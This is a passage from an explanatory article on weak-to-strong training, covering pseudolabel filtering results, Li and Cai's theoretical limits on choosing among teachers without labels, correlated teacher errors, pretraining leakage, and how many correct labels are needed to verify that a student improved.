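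The table gives average accuracy on those five benchmarks for the largest student in each of two model families.

| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on unfiltered pseudolabels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on filtered pseudolabels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

In six of eight teacher-student pairings, filtered pseudolabels did as well as correct labels or better, within statistical error. This is far better than the 2023 results, but the two are hard to compare because Uzunoğlu and colleagues had correct labels for a related task.

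Even with those labels, the method works only if the activations that accompany correct answers on the labelled questions also accompany correct answers on the new ones. This assumption held well between different multiple-choice benchmarks, but the filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

A user with several teachers also has to decide which to trust. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that no amount of unlabeled data can settle this, even for linear students. In the paper's example, each input consists of three values, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first teacher predicts 2u + z + v and the second predicts −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first teacher and −2u + z from the second. The correct answer is u/2 + v in one possible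 world and −u/2 − v in the other.

| Squared error | First world | Second world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first teacher | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second teacher | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second teacher | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on the first teacher produces a student that is worse than its teacher in the first world and better than its teacher in the second. The inputs, both teachers' predictions and both students are identical in the two worlds, so no procedure without correct labels can distinguish them. The best mixture gives the first teacher 5/8 of the weight in one world and 3/8 in the other, with a student error of 2 in each. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no such procedure can guarantee an expected error closer to the best in both.

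The student also picks up only some of the teacher's errors, so a more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. In another example from the same paper, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the teacher's largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

A few correct labels can supply the missing information. In the example with three signs, the correct answer is never zero and has opposite signs in the two worlds, so one exact label is enough to tell them apart. In general, choosing among m teachers leaves at most m − 1 unknown directions. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on these directions, not on the size of the student's representation, and prove matching lower bounds. The proofs apply only to students that are linear in their labels, so they don't cover ordinary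 fine-tuning of a whole network.

### Where the classical theorems stop applying

The earlier theorems concern how many correct labels a learner needs, and correct labels are scarce. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher can label every input, but its mistakes follow a pattern. If each pseudolabel independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over 25 similar inputs would be wrong only about 0.04% of the time. But if the teacher mislabels every scan from one machine, a majority vote over that machine's scans is wrong even with 25 million pseudolabels. The usual label-complexity formulas do not apply to such labels, because no number of them guarantees a small error.

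The student also differs from the classical learner. Unlabeled inputs don't help a learner if the labelling rule is independent of the input distribution, but a language model is pretrained on far more than bare inputs. Its training text includes reviews with their ratings and questions with their answers. In the results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was 26.8 points more accurate than its teacher before training on any pseudolabels, and filtered training added 7.7 points, so most of its lead came from pretraining.

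Successful experiments are therefore consistent with the impossibility results, since they show that pretraining had given the student a mostly correct relation between inputs and labels on the tasks tested. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their set-up and call it pretraining leakage, because the student's pretraining data already contained examples of people doing such tasks well. A model that surpasses people may have no such examples for the tasks it does best. It may also represent human errors accurately, which would make them easier to copy than a small model's errors.

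A relation learned in pretraining can be wrong, like any other assumption. If teacher and student learned the same misconception from similar text, they will agree on the wrong answer, so their disagreements can't be used to detect the error.

A fairly small number of correct labels can at least show whether the student has improved on its teacher, because only the inputs on which the two disagree matter. If the student corrects the teacher in 70% of the disagreements, about 40 correct labels on such inputs give an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that most of the disagreements are corrections. Those labels are easy to get for film reviews or chess puzzles, but people may be unable to provide them for the tasks that motivated Burns and colleagues, such as judging a million lines of complicated code.
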